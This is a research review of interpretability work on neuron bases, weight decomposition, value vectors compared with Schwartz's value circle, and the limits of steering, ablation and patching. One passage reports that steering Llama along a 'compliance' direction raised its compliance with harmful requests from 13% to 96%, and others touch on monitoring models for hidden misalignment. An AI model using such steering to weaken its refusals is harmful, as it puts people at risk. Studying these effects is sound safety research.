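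Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and helped discover the circuit that first illustrated superposition, now thinks the field misread this evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, makes the strongest case for returning to neurons. The original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the improved model had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things to save space. In the circuit, a car feature had seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

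Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows in small steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

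Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. The second choice is especially hard to make neutrally. A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly calls it polysemantic. It is just as easy to see one job where there are several, because an inventive reader can connect almost any two topics. A useful control would be to mix the firings of two unrelated neurons and measure how often the same reader finds one job for the mixture.

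Theory allows for both outcomes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) models each input as a combination of a few distinct hidden variables. It proves that if a network's activations can't be negative, the best code gives each variable its own neuron, but that with too few neurons, the best code spreads variables across them. Values fit the conditions for one neuron per variable poorly, as they do the conditions of the theorems on sparse dictionaries.

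### Circuits built from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers" with "like" rather than "likes". The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected the choice of verb, set all but the most influential neurons to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb.

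About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, counting a neuron separately at each word where it mattered. Circuits made of latents were no smaller for the same accuracy. To get this result, Arora and colleagues had to use neuron activations before multiplication by w. Earlier comparisons had used the block's output, which needed circuits about 100 times as large. One would expect this difference if the nonlinearity makes neurons privileged. They also had to use a better method of estimating influence, because neurons still did somewhat worse than latents with the usual one.

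In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group never changed the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Individual neurons can therefore have recognisable functions, but the six groups cover fewer than a tenth of the influential neurons.

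Neurons may also explain why some latents survive retraining. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In a dictionary of 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of single neurons. A dictionary of a million latents had only 22,000 matches, of which 10,500 were near-copies. The layer has 20,480 neurons if one counts each sign separately.

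The copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's match to the original block in how small input changes affect the output. Many other latents had barely moved from their random starting points. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at neuron directions instead, 92% ended up resembling a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start, and the dictionary was just as accurate. The two dictionaries score almost equally on the training objective, so stability across seeds depends partly on where training begins.

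Neurons also miss things that transcoders find. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Gemma used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", while transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons responded to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such combinations. A latent for seeking power could raise the same doubt, since it might combine neurons for elections, threats and promotions that the model never uses as a unit.

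### How much of a neuron a description captures

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

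AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and described them in words. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. If a neuron fires on Colorado, the description "American states" would pass nearly as well, and only passages about Utah or Texas would expose the error. Two other tests are more demanding. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

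Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's firings by the other neurons that caused or responded to them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers say some are genuinely polysemantic.

The 92.2% is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out the "shared expert", an MLP that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when this expert is included, though choosing the strongest across all experts would lower this to 12%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if every neuron had a one-line description,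 explaining one predicted token could take hundreds of thousands of lines. The 200 neurons in the grammar circuit were enough only because the task was so narrow.

As with unstable latents, an effect that is small on average could still be large in rare decisions, such as whether to hide a mistake. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results come from and suggests several kinds for further tests, including system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. Such texts matter most for values, because a neuron that fires on courtroom scenes in web pages might do something else when an agent discovers fraud and has to decide whether to report it.

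A neuron is simpler to describe by what it adds to the residual stream than by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons add using the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and adds "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

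A roughly fixed meaning across layers would make it easier to compare value vectors from different layers. But while the output of a neuron that adds "John" is easy to name, a push towards candour might slightly affect the choice of many words, and no short list of words would then identify it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts, and a value could well be spread across at least as many.

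### Decomposing the weights

Other researchers decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting a sparse autoencoder into a model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues make the more basic objection that activations are the results of a computation, and a dictionary can reproduce them without working the way the network does. In the extreme case, a transcoder with one latent for every text in its training data would reproduce the activations perfectly but show nothing about how the model produced them or what it would do with a new text.

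Their method splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The method splits a weight matrix into pieces plus a remainder, Δ, which should be small. Each piece projects the input onto one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The matrix alone doesn't determine the pieces. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into one piece for each number, or into one piece that copies their average to both places and another that restores the difference. If only one of the numbers is nonzero at a time, the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs both. The method therefore looks for pieces that add up to the weights, with only a few needed on any input.

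A second network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. Training then removes the unimportant pieces fully or partly, in many combinations, and requires the output to stay the same. Some combinations are random, and others come from an adversary that searches for the most damaging one. This discourages feature splitting, because if ten narrow copies replaced one general piece, some of the nine copies rated unimportant would often remain switched on and make the output too large.

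Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more latents when more were available. Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to forms of "to be". The attention pieces usually spanned several attention heads, the units researchers had previously studied. Editing one piece by hand changed how the model predicted emoticons.

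The stable count is better evidence of a natural number of parts than anything in the dictionary-size experiments, but it doesn't show that the parts are the right ones. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The adversary could also do great damage by removing pieces marked as unimportant. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every attack, since an adversary can add up tiny interference from thousands of idle pieces, but they haven't settled how much it should survive.

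The decomposition also depends on what the researchers count as simple. Even when each piece was limited to one input and one output direction, some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that the model needs often. They say they have no principled measure of simplicity. Grouping pieces into larger mechanisms requires another setting, which they didn't tune carefully. The approach has become more reliable since *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which tested an early version on a small hand-built network whose correct decomposition was known. That version recovered roughly the right parts, but slight changes in the settings caused large divergences. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same requirements but changed how training enforces them, and the 2026 method builds on it.

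Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early work on dictionaries, now gives full decomposition a lower priority. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had turned towards work that could help with safety sooner, such as monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words.

### From neurons to a value direction

Neurons let a researcher break down a value score exactly. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each earlier neuron with activation a and output weights w contributes a × (p·w) to the score of an honesty probe with weights p. If a reply scores 6, one neuron might contribute 4 × 1 = 4, another 2 × 0.5 = 1, and attention the remaining 1. Given the probe, the researcher has no choices to make in this calculation, because the model supplies every a and w.

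The researcher still chooses the direction p, and a probe and a difference in means would give different lists of contributing neurons. A direction by itself also doesn't correspond to a unique set of neurons. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so many combinations of neurons can add the same vector.

If one neuron contributed most of the honesty score across varied conversations, the unit would come from the model. If 5,000 neurons each contributed a little, the honesty direction would again be a sum the researcher had chosen, with weights that depended on the probe and the texts. Keeping the 50 largest contributions would give a different direction from keeping the 500 largest.

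Such a sum could still be privileged if a later part of the model uses it. A neuron's gate weights are a direction in the stream, and S acts on the stream's projection onto that direction. If the 5,000 contributions added up along a later neuron's gate weights, the model itself would compute the sum. So researchers should compare a proposed value direction with the weights that read from the stream as well as with the vectors that neurons write to it.

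Even when the unit is a neuron, somebody has to decide that it concerns a value. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons connected with distress in Gemma 3 27B. They prompted the model with impossible arithmetic puzzles, traced the influence of a distress steering vector through later neurons, and had another language model keep the neurons that seemed related to apology or distress. The steering vector and the filter therefore supplied the category, even though the neurons are the model's own. Even a neuron that fired only on lies would leave open whether it reflects the model's values, because the model would also need it to play a con artist.

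## Value vectors compared across extraction methods

Many value vectors represent values listed in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which also predicts which values go together and which conflict. Researchers can therefore extract a vector for each value, check whether the vectors are related as the theory predicts, and see whether different extraction methods give similar results.

### Schwartz's circle

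Schwartz developed his theory of values from questionnaires given in many countries. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values adjacent and conflicting ones opposite. Because the circle is continuous, psychologists have been able to divide it into ten values and, in a later version, 19.

*Steering Geometry* uses a list of 20, which puts neighbouring values 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is

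cos(18° × k)

where k is the number of steps between them, counted the shorter way round. Caring for people in one's own group is one step from concern for equality and justice for everyone, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. It is five steps from tradition, which gives cos 90° = 0, and ten steps from dominance over other people, which gives cos 180° = −1. Human questionnaire answers fit the circle only approximately, so a model's vectors shouldn't be expected to fit it perfectly either.

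### Seven methods on the same data

The dataset has about 26,000 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that doesn't. Nearly all the items come from real arguments in which crowdworkers had marked the values. A person wrote the first answer, and a language model wrote the second. The second answer might, for example, object to the cost of a proposal or dispute its facts.

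With 200 items per value, the researchers used each method to extract 20 vectors. They subtracted the average of the 20 from each one, which removes anything the vectors all share, such as the difference between human and machine writing. They then computed the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs and its rank correlation with the predicted similarity. A correlation of 1 would mean that the theory puts the pairs in exactly the right order, and 0 that it doesn't help. (As with any cosine, the results depend on how one measures angles in activation space.)

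Four methods start from the activations. Contrastive addition uses a difference in means, and sparse-autoencoder steering uses a similar difference in latent strengths. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the difference in means, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path towards the side that a classifier associates with the value. The other three start from the output. OPT and BiPO train a vector until the model favours the value-expressing answers, and COLD-Steer estimates how one training step would shift the activations.

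The table gives results for two base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. "Match" is the correlation with the circle, and "gain" is the percentage-point increase in how often the model picks the value-expressing answer out of two.

| Method | Match, Qwen3.5 9B | Gain, Qwen3.5 9B | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
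| Contrastive addition | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The methods don't recover the same vectors, since identical sets of vectors would have identical cosines. On Qwen, OPT steers about as well as sparse-autoencoder steering, but its vectors show almost no trace of the circle. We would expect this if many vectors can produce the same change in a score, because training on the output doesn't favor the one that matches the model's own representation. *Steering Geometry* calls such vectors shortcuts. OPT's vectors may also just be noisy. Training each one several times from different starting points and checking whether the average recovers the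 circle could test this.

The top three methods are all built on a difference in means, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ODESteer, which isn't built on one, does only slightly better than the raw activations. The two kinds of method steer equally well only on Qwen. On Llama, the top three methods steer two to three times as well as the rest. The study reports two figures for contrastive addition on Llama, 0.50 and, in its comparison of different models, 0.37, so the match may depend on details of the set-up.

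In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the match falls from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse-autoencoder steering and from 0.46 to 0.24 for contrastive addition. The researchers suggest that later training weakens a value structure the model acquired earlier.

They also tested whether the circle predicts side effects. They steered towards one value, measured the change in accuracy on each of the others, and corrected for some vectors having strong effects on every value and some values being easy to raise. If the theory holds, steering towards benevolence should raise accuracy on universalism and lower it on power. With the activation-based methods, the effect tended to decline with distance around the circle, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. With the output-based methods, the correlations were at most 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

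The researchers argue that a method's match with the circle predicts these side effects better than its gain does. On their main measure, the correlations are 0.84 for match and 0.78 for gain, but 14 combinations of method and model are too few to show which predicts better.

### Is the circle in the model or in the texts?

*Steering Geometry* reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for its best result. The test behind it treats the 190 pairs of vectors as independent observations, but they aren't, because each of the 20 vectors appears in 19 pairs. The usual solution is a matrix permutation test (Mantel test), which the study doesn't report. This test shuffles the names of the vectors many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

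The main result would probably pass a permutation test. Even if the vectors formed a perfect circle in random order, which is a difficult case for the test, a rough calculation gives a correlation of 0.5 in about one shuffle in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.24, like that of contrastive addition after instruction tuning, in about one in 100. The order of the vectors is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values greatly overstate the certainty.

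A more serious problem is that one argument can have several value labels. If annotators label an argument for free school meals as both caring and concern for equality, it can contribute to both vectors and make them more similar, regardless of how the model represents those values. Neighbouring values are the most likely to share arguments. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a sample that favoured arguments with a single label, the match for contrastive addition fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. About half the arguments in this sample still had several labels, so overlap could also explain part of the remaining match. The test of side effects has the same weakness because its questions come from the same arguments.

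Even without any overlap, the circle could come from the meaning of the texts. People defend caring and equality with similar reasons, and a model that understands those reasons will represent them similarly. Paraphrasing every question and answer hardly changed the match, which rules out particular wordings as the cause but not meaning, since paraphrases preserve it. A better control would be to run the same texts through a text-embedding model, which represents their meaning but makes no choices, and compute the same correlation. If it also reached 0.5, the language model's circle would not be evidence about what the model values.

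Two other results from the study fit this explanation. The match is better in base models, which learn to continue text by all kinds of writers, than in models trained to act as a particular assistant. It also rises with size, from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.41 in the 12-billion-parameter version, which is expected if larger models understand arguments better. Neither result rules out that the models have values of their own, but the dataset includes no questions about what the models prefer. The vectors are directions for expressing values, probably mixed with topic.

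### Intrinsic and prompted vectors

Han and colleagues kept the extraction method the same but varied how they got the model to express a value. Three models answered 26,334 user queries, once without instructions about values and once with a system prompt telling the model to prioritise a particular value. The researchers call the difference-in-means vector from the first condition *intrinsic* and the one from the second *prompted*.

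The term "intrinsic" may be too strong. In the paper's example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is a reply to a question about getting a higher salary, while the answer that doesn't express it is a reply to someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity. Almost any helpful assistant would express achievement in the first case and not in the second. The vector therefore partly captures what users asked about rather than the model's own values.

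The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value point in partly similar directions. To see what each contains beyond the overlap, Han and colleagues removed from each vector its projection onto the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (1, 0) and the prompted one is (2, 1), the remainder of the prompted vector is (0, 1). They then steered the model with the two original vectors and the two remainders. The table shows the average change in Qwen2.5 7B's scores across ten values and five languages, first on a questionnaire that Schwartz designed for people and then on free-form answers to its items.

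| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (rated 0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic remainder | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both remainders still raise the scores, though each is perpendicular to the other full vector. A model can therefore have at least two perpendicular directions that both steer towards benevolence, so successful steering can't identify a unique benevolence direction. Han and colleagues emphasise that the prompted remainder keeps more of its effect on the questionnaire, which they also used to choose the layers for steering. In free-form answers, the two remainders are about equal.

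The analysis then divided the plane containing the two vectors into a shared axis, for what they have in common, and a perpendicular axis, for how they differ. One end of the perpendicular axis counts as unique to the intrinsic vector and the other as unique to the prompted one. The two "unique" parts are opposites by definition, so any difference between them could be a single property that increases in one direction and decreases in the other.

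The researchers then looked for *value neurons*, whose output weights have a large component in this plane, and grouped them by their closest axis. Strengthening the shared neurons in Qwen2.5 7B raised its questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average, compared with 0.86 for the neurons unique to prompting and 0.39 for the intrinsic ones. In the 1.5B version, strengthening any of the three groups lowered the average score.

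Some shared neurons had fitting descriptions, such as institutional risk and safety for security. But the method selected between 5,663 and 36,929 shared neurons, depending on the cut-off, and only 5 to 9% of the selected neurons had descriptions recognisably related to values. So most "value neurons" simply write partly in the direction of a vector the researchers had already chosen.

The parts unique to each vector seem to differ in their effects. Steering with the part unique to the intrinsic vector produced more varied wording than steering with the part unique to the prompted one. Intrinsic vectors also raised the probability of a wider range of words, whereas prompted vectors mainly raised the probability of the value's own vocabulary, such as "success" for achievement. Han and colleagues checked whether the system prompts had supplied these words by writing prompts that described the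 behaviour without naming the value. This partly restored the variety, but the resulting vectors still mainly promoted a narrow vocabulary.

The researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value, and the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Prompting had therefore added a similar component to every value vector, which the researchers interpret as compliance with instructions. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference, the share of harmful requests it complied with under at least one of nine system prompts rose from 13% to 96%.

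"Compliance" may be too broad a name for this direction. Steering along it made two models slightly more likely to follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but it cut Llama's accuracy on simple constraints, such as using a keyword, from 30% to 15%. Whatever the direction represents, a prompted "benevolence" vector contains a component that has little to do with benevolence and can weaken a model's refusals.

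Han and colleagues also tested whether their shared axes form Schwartz's circle, and unlike *Steering Geometry*, they compared the result with shuffled labels. They rotated and scaled the ten axes to fit the circle as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation the fit explained:

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
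| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The real labels scored higher than the shuffled ones in all three models, but in two of them the axes fit hardly any better than random directions. Random directions also did better than shuffled labels, even though neither contains any information about the theory, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The fit is better when the ten values are grouped into four broad regions of the circle, but with so few groups, random directions also score above 0.5.

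### What the examples add to a vector

The choice of examples can change a vector even when the value and the model stay the same. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, first asked GPT-4o to write texts that did and didn't express security. The positive texts were often about digital or financial matters, and the negative ones rarely were. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, 22 weren't among the 25 most frequent in the negative texts. A classifier trained on these texts would partly learn to detect digital and financial topics.

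To prevent this, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. This reduced the number of unshared words from 22 to 8. They then trained a linear probe on each layer and used its weights as the value vector. To steer the model, they added just enough of the vector for the probe to classify the activation as expressing the value with a chosen confidence. A separate classifier turned steering off for queries unrelated to the value. They report that this method, called ConVA, controls all ten of Schwartz's values more reliably than the alternatives they tested, without making the text less fluent.

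Matching the contexts removes one bias but requires deciding what the opposite of security is. The rewritten texts typically use words like "freely" and "unpredictability", which suggest self-direction and stimulation, two values across Schwartz's circle from security. If the examples already contrast security with freedom, the vectors for the two values will tend to point in opposite directions. Finding the circle in these vectors would then partly be recovering a contrast that GPT-4o wrote into the texts.

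The choice of tokens also matters. When Han and colleagues averaged activations over whole answers, the resulting intrinsic vectors raised Llama 3.1 8B's questionnaire score by 1.42 points. Vectors computed from only the last five tokens of the same answers lowered it by 1.34. Han and colleagues also trained probes on the same activations. The probes classified answers almost perfectly, but steering with their weights raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means.

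Vectors with the same name can also differ in meaning. In Qwen2.5 7B, the intrinsic vector for power promotes words such as "strategic", "market" and "portfolio", while the prompted vector promotes "authority" and "dominance". The power vector that Jin and colleagues extracted from Llama 3 8B promotes "politician", but also "lifetime" and "however". A monitor built on the intrinsic Qwen vector might react to a business plan and miss an agent that was taking control from its users.

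There is also some evidence that the methods agree. Han and colleagues compared their vectors with directions for altruism and forgiveness that another team had extracted from the same model. Their intrinsic benevolence vector had cosine similarities of 0.31 with altruism and 0.37 with forgiveness, while their power vector had similarities of 0.03 and −0.21. Steering towards power increased the model's power-seeking in a benchmark of text-based games, and steering towards benevolence reduced it. The vectors evidently carry information about the values they are named after, but a cosine of 0.37 is an angle of 68 degrees, so vectors for related concepts can still be far apart when they come from different extraction procedures.

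### Changing the list

If the categories belong to the model, they should still appear when the analysis uses a different theory. *Steering Geometry* repeats its analysis with moral foundations theory, which puts care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in another. With activation-based methods, vectors from the same group were more similar than vectors from different groups, by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. With output-based methods, the difference was close to zero. This analysis used only texts with a single label, so overlapping labels can't explain the result.

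However, there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a group of two and a group of four. The theory's grouping would come out best by chance one time in 15, so the test can't provide strong evidence. The test also doesn't show whether the two theories describe the same thing. One could check whether a combination of Schwartz's vectors for tradition and conformity reproduces the vector for authority. If it does, the two lists may divide the same region of activation space differently.

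*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used another list, with 17 dimensions from psychological questionnaires, including empathy, resilience and social cynicism. The researchers had two small models answer the questionnaires in 100 different roles and with no role, amplifying one of 25 sparse-autoencoder latents at a time. An algorithm then used the scores to infer a graph with arrows from each value to those it seemed to influence.

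The researchers then tested the graphs on new roles and questions. When one value changed, the values downstream of it changed in 57 to 74% of cases, compared with 46 to 56% for the other values. A reference graph did worse, with its downstream values changing less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human ones. But GPT-4o drew the reference graph, guided by Schwartz's theory, and nobody measured it in people. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o poorly predicts how two smaller models respond, but doesn't provide evidence about how those models differ from humans.

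The arrows are also doubtful. Algorithms of this kind usually assume that no hidden factor affects several variables at once, but giving one of the models a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values. Each latent changed only about four values, but the latents still didn't correspond one-to-one to the values on the list.

A harder test would start without a list of values. Researchers could search for directions in a broad range of conversations and decisions, and compare them with named values only afterwards. (Directions trained on a model's choices also avoid a list, but they rank options without identifying the values behind the ranking.) For Schwartz's categories to count as found, the directions would have to match them much better than they match shuffled labels, a rival theory or an invented list of the same length. Researchers would have to fix the criterion for a match in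 advance, because a large dictionary contains something close to almost any concept. The same directions would also have to reappear with other seeds, dictionary sizes and texts.

Even then, the search might support only part of the theory. In Qwen2.5 7B, two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared axes that Han and colleagues extracted, compared with 22% if the axes were mutually perpendicular. If a search without a list found the same two dimensions, with values arranged around them in Schwartz's order, it would be reasonable to say that the model has this structure. But a continuous circle has no boundary between benevolence and universalism, so the number of value vectors would still depend on how finely the researcher divided it.

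## What steering, ablation and patching can establish

Han and colleagues could steer a model towards benevolence with either of two perpendicular directions, so successful steering doesn't show which direction the model uses. Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations (ablation), or copy some activations from a run on one text into a run on another (activation patching). These three methods support different causal claims.

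### Four causal claims

| Claim about an honesty direction | Experiment that bears on it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: adding the direction makes replies more honest | Steering | Whether the model ever becomes honest this way by itself |
| Necessity: without the direction, the model stops being honest | Ablation | Whether the ablation damaged something more general, such as understanding the question |
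| Actual use: ordinary differences along the direction cause ordinary differences in honesty | Patching the projection from one ordinary run into another | Whether the patched activation is one the model could reach by itself |
| Uniqueness: no other direction does the same job | Searching for alternatives and testing them with the original direction removed | Whether a better search would find more |

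Suppose that a model admits a mistake whenever the larger of two numbers, a and b, exceeds 1. Both are 2 when the model has noticed a mistake and 0 when it hasn't. Raising a from 0 to 2 is sufficient to make the model admit mistakes it never made. But setting a to 0 after the model has noticed a mistake changes nothing, because b is still 2. A researcher who only steered would conclude that a controls candour, and one who only ablated would conclude that a is irrelevant. Setting both to 0 would stop the model from admitting the mistake, which would reveal the redundancy.

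Ablation usually sets the projection to zero. For the toy activation (3, −1, 2) and the arrow (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the first section, the projection is 3.4, and subtracting 3.4 times the arrow leaves (0.96, −1, −0.72). If projections on ordinary replies run from 2 to 5, zero is outside that range, and the behaviour may change for that reason alone. Replacing the projection with its average over ordinary replies avoids this problem.

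### How a patch can work through an unused direction

Patching along a direction replaces only the activation's projection onto that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can change the output even when the model doesn't use the direction.

A model's activations might be (1, 0) on honest replies and (−1, 0) on dishonest ones. No later layer uses the first number. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but increasing it would cause later layers to make the reply more honest.

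The direction halfway between the two axes is (0.71, 0.71). Honest replies have a projection of 0.71 onto it and dishonest ones −0.71. Patching the honest projection into a dishonest run adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The model becomes honest because the second number is now 1. But copying the entire honest activation would have left the second number at 0 and the output unchanged. The patch used the first axis to detect a difference between the texts and the second to change the output, but the model itself never connects the two. Makelov and colleagues call the first axis disconnected, the second dormant and the result an interpretability illusion.

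"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes a direction in GPT-2 whose effect under patching depended mostly on a component that the model's later computation ignores. GPT-2 had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is Mary. The researchers trained a direction among the neurons of one MLP block so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The patch removed 46.7% of the preference for the right name, whereas patching the whole block slightly strengthened it. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the effect shrank to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test. This is reassuring for value vectors, most of which come from the residual stream.

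### The reply and what followed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the training method, distributed alignment search (DAS), which several of them had developed. They pointed out that the MLP patch switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In their example, the measure would count a drop in a model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a loss of about half the preference. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three patches of this strength together could switch it.

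Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction isn't illusory just because part of it has no effect on later layers. Activations vary in many ways that don't affect later layers, so a good direction will often have such a part. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with the activation (x, 0, x) and the output weights (0, 2, 1). The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. Removing the part that has no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector produces only 20% of the original effect.

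This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the remaining vector produces the full effect once it is rescaled to that length. But the bad direction in this network would pass too, because the output depends on a single line in activation space, and whatever remains of any direction after the removal lies on that line. So this toy network can't be used to check whether the test works. It is still true in general that an ignored part is not enough to show that a direction is an illusion.

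Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions, including simple ones based on a difference in means, produce activations unlike those in ordinary runs. The difference is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that ordinary text does not.

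In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. But when they trained DAS directions to switch "he" and "she", 81–100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways, provided the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On a grammar task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5 7B.

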